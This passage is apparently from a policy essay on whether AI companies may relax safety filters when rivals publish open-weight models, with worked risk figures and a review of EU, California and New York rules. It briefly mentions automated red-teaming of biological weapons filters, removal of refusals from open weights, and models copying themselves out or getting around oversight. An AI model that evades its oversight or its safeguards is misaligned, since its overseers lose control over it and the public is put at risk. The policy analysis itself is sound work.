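Even a company that is more careful has to use its influence for something. Amodei answered Calvin by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, including very aggressive filtering of biology questions, a delay to Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these were large sacrifices, although he thinks circumstances forced several of them. Calvin's list includes the company's internal spending on faster AI research and the February rewrite.

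GovAI's judgement of the rewrite was mixed. It thought Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. GovAI preferred the last option because the exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to understate the risk it added. But it also thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning and could have led others to act, while a report that admits to unacceptable risk but defends a release won't have the same effect. Karnofsky expects the opposite reaction to a pause, and nobody has tested either prediction.

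### Safeguards that mostly block honest users

A filter that stops attackers also stops some security researchers and biologists. After another developer releases an open-weight model, fewer attackers may try to use the company's model, but the filter inconveniences honest users as much as before. If the filter now does little good and the same amount of harm, the company should loosen it.

In a hypothetical example, a company receives a million cybersecurity requests a month, 1,000 of them from attackers. Its filter blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and mistakenly blocks 1% of everyone else's. It stops 900 malicious requests and 9,990 honest ones, or about 11 honest requests for each malicious one. If attackers then move 60% of their requests to an open model, the filter stops 360 malicious requests and the same 9,990 honest ones, or about 28 for each malicious one.

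Some attackers left because of the filter, and they may come back if the company removes it, especially if the closed model is better. The logs can't show what attackers could do without the filter, so a company that looked only at them might conclude that the filter had become two and a half times less worthwhile. The company should compare what attackers could do with and without the filter, as the earlier risk formula does.

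For honest users too, exempting people the company has vetted is a better response than weakening the filter. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections already include such exemptions. If vetted users send 70% of the honest requests, the filter in the example wrongly blocks 2,997 requests a month instead of 9,990. That is about 8 wrongly blocked requests for each malicious request it stops, fewer than before the open release.

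Karnofsky raises a more difficult objection, which concerns Anthropic's own staff. He isn't sure that making the company's models resist attempts to get help with biological weapons was worth the effort. He also worries that the company's focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from ordinary security work that would have helped against many threats. He adds that staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

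Safeguards do have these drawbacks, but an open release doesn't cause them. If a safeguard was a poor use of effort before the release, the company should have replaced it then. Strict requirements can also make safeguards less burdensome over time. Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to develop more accurate filters. A company that relaxes its requirements as soon as a filter becomes annoying is under less pressure to build a better one.

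### The case GovAI made in 2025

The most complete argument against weakening safeguards is an October 2025 GovAI brief by Williams and colleagues. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by then referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave much justification. Google DeepMind had just removed the line making its adoption of protections depend on other companies. None of the six cited competitive pressure. The researchers suspect this pressure matters anyway because safeguards take time and money, but they also think a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

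Critics mainly object that companies can't reliably make the judgement these clauses depend on. A company can misjudge the other model's abilities, its safeguards, or the effect on total risk. If it has an 80% chance of being right about each, and its errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right about all three.

Judging whether a model needs stronger safeguards is hard, even with complete access to it. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model needed them. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are badly placed to measure other developers' safeguards.

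The researchers also object that misuse, accidents and loss of control can all increase when a second company relaxes its safeguards. They add that weaker safeguards could damage public trust and expose companies to lawsuits.

They recommend little, and leave specific remedies for companies, industry bodies and governments to later briefs. They think marginal risk is a sensible idea in general, but that nobody should accept comparisons with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. That caution seems right for a practice with so few known cases, but it leaves open what a company should do after a release that does meet its trigger for weakening safeguards.

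### Judging one's own case

A company saves money if its own estimate of the added risk is low, so its finding that relaxing safeguards is harmless deserves less weight than the same finding from someone with nothing to gain. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies will overrate their own protections and underrate their competitors', and that competition will make both errors worse.

Vague standards make these errors harder to catch. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes OpenAI's requirements for High models as "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. If outsiders don't know how good OpenAI's safeguards normally have to be, they will have difficulty telling how far an adjustment has lowered them.

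OpenAI also decides which dangers its framework covers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the company dropped persuasion as a risk category and defends only against threats it can describe in detail, an approach he thinks is doomed, particularly for models that can copy themselves and act independently. An estimate under section 4.3 has the same weakness, because it would count the risk added by weaker filters only for the kinds of attack OpenAI has thought of.

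Coggins, Saeri and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices* (2025). They sorted the framework's provisions by whether they require, encourage, discourage or allow an action. They found that it calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of known AI risks, and that it allows the CEO to deploy even very dangerous systems. On their reading, removing section 4.3 would change less than one might hope, since OpenAI's leaders could still approve weak safeguards through the ordinary process.

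The best reply to the conflict-of-interest argument is that strict commitments create a conflict of interest too. Anthropic's old policy could have forced the company to stop development if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. GovAI reports that this gave Anthropic a reason not to declare the threshold crossed. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led to unreasonable decisions.

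Removing every exception would therefore move the temptation to a different judgement, which is a reason to give outsiders a role in both. An independent evaluator could check whether a company's model has crossed a threshold, and whether weaker filters would do no harm, as the company claims. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Neither company's framework lets such evaluators veto a decision to relax safeguards.

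### Norms and the case for regulation

Weakening a safeguard can do harm well beyond a company's own model, because governments find it easier to require protections that companies already use than ones nobody has tried. If a careful company drops a protection because another developer lacks it, lawmakers lose some of the evidence that the protection is affordable, just when they might want to impose it on that developer.

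There is some evidence that one developer's safety policies influence other developers and lawmakers. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the ideas behind such frameworks helped shape laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. But those laws mostly require companies to publish and follow a framework, and few require particular safeguards, so the influence of any one filter is harder to establish.

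Defenders of the 2026 rewrite would answer that a promise has little value as a norm if everyone expects the company to break it. Karnofsky makes the fair point that when Anthropic admits it can't keep risks low by itself, it also gives governments a reason to act.

The admission helps only if the company then argues hard for regulation. GovAI thinks Anthropic's efforts fell short of what Anthropic's own reasoning called for, though GovAI acknowledges that the politics are difficult. Section 4.3 requires no lobbying, so a company that relaxes its safeguards under such a clause can take the savings and do nothing to make the exception less necessary.

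The industry has acknowledged part of the problem. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warned in June 2025 that the way companies use marginal risk could lead to "risk creep", and suggested that companies might harmonise their practices.

### What else a company could do

A company that faces a dangerous open release has other choices, and it can combine them.

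| Response | Does it help against attackers who use the open model? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safeguards and publish the absolute risk | No | The public may ignore the warning |
| Restrict the strongest abilities to trusted users | No | Small organisations may struggle to get access |
| Fund defences | Yes | Much less effective in biology than in cybersecurity |
| Press for rules that bind outsiders | Only for future releases | Slow, and no law can recall published weights |

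If a company publishes the absolute risk from its models, a competitor's carelessness can't make them look safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the expected harm from its models' known misbehaviour as low. It is less confident about hidden misbehaviour that affects a model's conduct everywhere, and describes catastrophic harm from that as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A better or worse open model elsewhere wouldn't change either judgement much. GovAI would like companies to take further steps that would burden them little, such as promising minimum staffing for safety goals or requiring the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level.

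A company can also keep improving its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished building an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounties, which reward people for finding such weaknesses. If the system works as described, it could make strong filters cheaper to maintain, which would weaken the argument from cost.

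Restricting access by trust is the most direct answer to complaints that safeguards burden users, and both OpenAI and Anthropic already do it. Deciding whom to trust is difficult. A large bank can prove that it employs security staff, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no institution to vouch for them. Attackers can also steal trusted users' accounts, so companies still need to monitor those accounts.

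**Funding defences.** In the earlier worked example, a company that kept all its safeguards could still expect 1.08 successful attacks a year after the open release. People using the open model carried out 0.81 of these, or 75%, which the company's filters couldn't prevent. Money spent on finding and fixing flaws in widely used software could help prevent those attacks, and it would also help against attacks that use the company's own model.

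Dropping the company's filters would raise the expected number of attacks from 1.08 to 2.00. If the company spent the savings on defence, the new defences would have to prevent 46% of all attacks just to offset that increase. Few programmes are likely to do that well on one company's savings. Funding defence while keeping the filters is much safer, and it is the only one of the four responses that reduces the harm done by a model that is already available.

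If the underlying problem is that careful companies can't act alone, the natural remedy is to press for binding rules. Amodei's November essay proposes laws with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic's policy goes further in principle. It describes outside bodies that would decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough, under standards that countries try to harmonise.

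The details of a rule that binds every developer could still favour the company that proposes them. thezvi writes that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing, and adds that Amodei's later essay opposes overriding state law that broadly. A rule that binds non-signatories would reduce the need for clauses that let a company weaken its safeguards when competitors lack them, but a weak national rule that replaced stronger state ones could also lower the standard for careful companies.

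## What the law requires when rivals are less careful

Some governments already have binding rules for AI developers. The relevant questions for each law are whether it covers a developer that has made no voluntary commitments, including one that publishes its weights, and whether another company could lower its safeguards because of that developer and still comply. The European Union's AI Act covers such developers better than any American law does. California's law mostly holds a company to a framework the company writes itself, so a clause in that framework could make it lawful to weaken safeguards.

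### The EU's AI Act and open weights

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. A developer such as Moonshot can therefore come under the Act just by publishing weights for Europeans to download.

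Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), open-source developers could skip the documentation that other developers had to keep for regulators and for companies building on their models, but they still needed a copyright policy. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

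Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models and infrastructure. An open licence removes none of these duties, so a developer whose open-weight model met OpenAI's trigger would often have the same legal duties as OpenAI.

That could change if the Commission narrows the rules. The independent experts who drafted the safety part of the EU's code for these models assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 developers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to limit the duties to frontier models. Open models trail the frontier by several months, and OpenAI's High threshold doesn't rise as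 the frontier moves. Under a narrower rule, an open model could therefore be dangerous enough to meet OpenAI's High threshold but too far behind the frontier to legally count as having systemic risk.

### Risk acceptance in the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. It is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance.

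The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to define tiers for each main systemic risk "in terms of model capabilities". Signatories may add other measures, such as risk estimates. They must explain why the tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks "stemming from the model" to be acceptable. If they aren't, it must add protections, and hold the model back or withdraw it as necessary. The chapter's criteria for acceptable risk don't include competitors' carelessness.

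The earlier worked example shows how much the wording matters. After the open release, the company's model accounted for 0.20 successful attacks a year with safeguards and would account for 2.00 without them, so the risk stemming from that model would grow tenfold. Under section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework, the company would instead consider the total number of successful attacks, which would rise by only 85%.

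A signatory could still try to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to other models. The chapter suggests market analyses of other models' capabilities as one source of information, and signatories must consider the information they gather when judging whether a risk is acceptable. The chapter also describes biological and cyber risks partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, but it doesn't set a date for the comparison. If a downloadable model has already lowered those barriers, a company might claim that its own model lowers them very little.

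I doubt this argument would succeed. Signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, and before releasing a model they must send a detailed justification to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for overseeing AI. But the text doesn't rule the argument out.

The third draft, from March 2025, took a similar approach. Its commitment on risk acceptance required a company to compare its risk analysis with criteria it had set in advance, and didn't mention competitors' models. A separate commitment on risk analysis referred to "safe originator models", which resemble the safe reference models in the final text.

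### Where another developer's model does count

The final chapter has one explicit exemption based on other developers' releases. A signatory doesn't have to apply the chapter's security protections to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one downloadable model. The exemption applies whether or not the downloadable model's publisher is a signatory. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, includes the same exemption.

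The exemption makes sense for theft. It is stricter than Google DeepMind's 2025 provision because a model that only matches a public one doesn't qualify. But it doesn't specify how to compare models with different strengths. A company's model might trail Kimi K3 on most tests and still be better at biology, which would give a thief a good reason to want it.

The exemption is also too broad. It covers the whole security commitment, including measures against insiders, sabotage of training, and models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. A better open model elsewhere doesn't reduce any of these threats. The signatory would still have to keep the risk of losing control of its model acceptable under the rest of the chapter, which limits the harm the exemption could do.

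Under a second comparison, a signatory can skip some outside testing and publication if its model is about as safe as a "safe reference model" and, apart from minor differences, no more capable. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter came out or have passed the full assessment. The signatory must also know enough about it and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A dangerous model with its safeguards removed would fail that last condition.

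If the reference model stops qualifying, the signatory has six months to find another or carry out the steps it skipped. OpenAI's section 4.3 has no such deadline.

### Developers that didn't sign the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu aren't on the list.

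Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objecting that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta still has to comply with the Act itself. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that companies that don't sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

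A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it is reducing systemic risk. Meta could try to argue from marginal risk, as it did in its 2025 framework, without first fitting its case to the Code's tiers. The Act doesn't settle whether that would be enough, but Meta would have to persuade the Commission.

### California's framework law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes its main duties: companies must disclose how they manage risk, explain how they assess catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. According to CalMatters, large developers must write, implement and publish a safety framework. The law also requires them to follow it.

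SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover, such as thresholds and safeguards, but sets no minimum level of protection. A company whose framework has a clause like section 4.3 is still following its framework if it weakens its safeguards as the clause allows. A company without such a clause can add one if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company breaks the law if it weakens its safeguards in a way its framework doesn't allow, or makes a materially misleading statement about how it is following the framework.

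AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) notes that the law provides for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company counts as large only if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation can cost a large company at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is less helpful to a company that wants to cite a competitor. It excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). The exclusion covers information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a model such as Kimi K3. This is close to the pre-AI baseline discussed earlier, so an open release can't take a company's model outside the law merely because both models give the same answers. The definition determines which risks the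 framework has to address, but the company still chooses the safeguards.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and its definitions don't depend on where a developer is based. Its computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Alibaba and Xiaomi easily pass the revenue test, but start-ups such as Moonshot and Zhipu may not. A smaller developer above the computing threshold has to publish a shorter report on each new model and report serious incidents, but doesn't need a framework.

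The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law also protects whistleblowers. This could matter for competitor-conditional clauses, because employees may be the only people outside the leadership who can see how a company estimated the effect of weaker safeguards.

### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company couldn't have made such a release lawful by writing an exception into its own policy, although it might have argued that the risk was reasonable because similar models were available. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents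 within 72 hours, so they can probably relax their safeguards in a similar way to developers in California.

The same question applies to Illinois's SB 315. Developers can include an exception for careless rivals more easily if a state lets them set their own standard than if the state sets it.

The White House accord of September 2026 offers even less protection. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and no foreign developer did. An auditor might notice that a company had weakened its safeguards, but the government couldn't use the accord to make the company restore them.

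| Rule | Does it cover developers that signed nothing? | Does it cover open weights? | Can a company relax because of a competitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the model is on the EU market | Yes, with full duties for systemic risk | Not settled, but the company must still reduce systemic risk |
| EU Code, safety chapter | No | Yes, for signatories | Security only, if a better open model exists; otherwise its own model's risk must stay acceptable |
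| California SB 53 | Yes, above the size thresholds | Yes | Yes, if its framework allows it |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers | Yes | Probably, by the same route |
| White House accord | No | Yes, for signatories | Nothing legally prevents it |

### OpenAI's legal and voluntary frameworks

A company can keep its legal duties separate from its voluntary promises, as OpenAI does. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the framework that California requires it to publish and follow, has no equivalent of section 4.3. The Preparedness Framework also covers practices that, in OpenAI's words, "go beyond current legal requirements".

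OpenAI must follow the legal framework, so no cut to safeguards under section 4.3 can leave more risk than that document allows, though OpenAI itself decides what risk is acceptable. Breaking the Preparedness Framework would not automatically break California's law, but misleading the public about it could.

The framework's thresholds partly depend on what other tools can do. For biological weapons, the middle tier still compares a model with the tools of 2021. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the middle tier by "removing existing bottlenecks" to scaling up operations, but OpenAI sets no date for "existing". If a downloadable model had already removed a bottleneck, OpenAI could argue that its own model hadn't, and keep it in the lowest tier. The framework's examples of middle-tier abilities would weaken that argument, because they describe what the model itself can do.

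The legal framework covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Section 4.3 also applies to safeguards on internal models. If OpenAI reduced security around a model it used only for its own research, that change could therefore fall partly outside the legal framework, even though outsiders see the least of what happens with internal models.

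OpenAI can change its legal framework, and promises to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. Adding a clause about competitors would probably be lawful in California. In the EU, OpenAI would also have to reconcile the clause with the Code it signed. OpenAI has published only a summary of the framework it gives the AI Office, so outsiders can't be sure that the full version has no such clause.

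### Developers abroad whose weights are already public

If a Chinese start-up publishes a model that breaks the EU's rules, the Commission can ask it to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The start-up could close its hosted service to Europeans and take down the official download, but it could not remove the copies that people had already made.

The Commission could also fine the start-up. A foreign developer of a systemic-risk model has to appoint a representative in the EU, so the Commission should at least have someone to contact. Collecting the money is harder if the start-up has no assets in Europe. Alibaba, which has a large business there, has much more to lose than a start-up that earns most of its revenue in China. California would face the same problem, because courts usually won't collect civil penalties for a foreign government.

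Regulators could instead turn to people closer to home who use the weights. But according to the third draft, someone who modifies a model should have duties only for the modification. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a modifier as a model developer only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Removing the model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the original computing, so someone who did this and published the result would probably have no duties under these rules. Criminal law would still apply to anyone who used the model in an attack.

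The law can do more about the start-up's next model. If the start-up wants European customers, it has to assess and reduce that model's systemic risks, and the Code suggests withholding the weights at first as one way to reduce them. A start-up that doesn't care about European customers can publish the weights anyway, and other companies could then cite that release as a reason to weaken their own safeguards.
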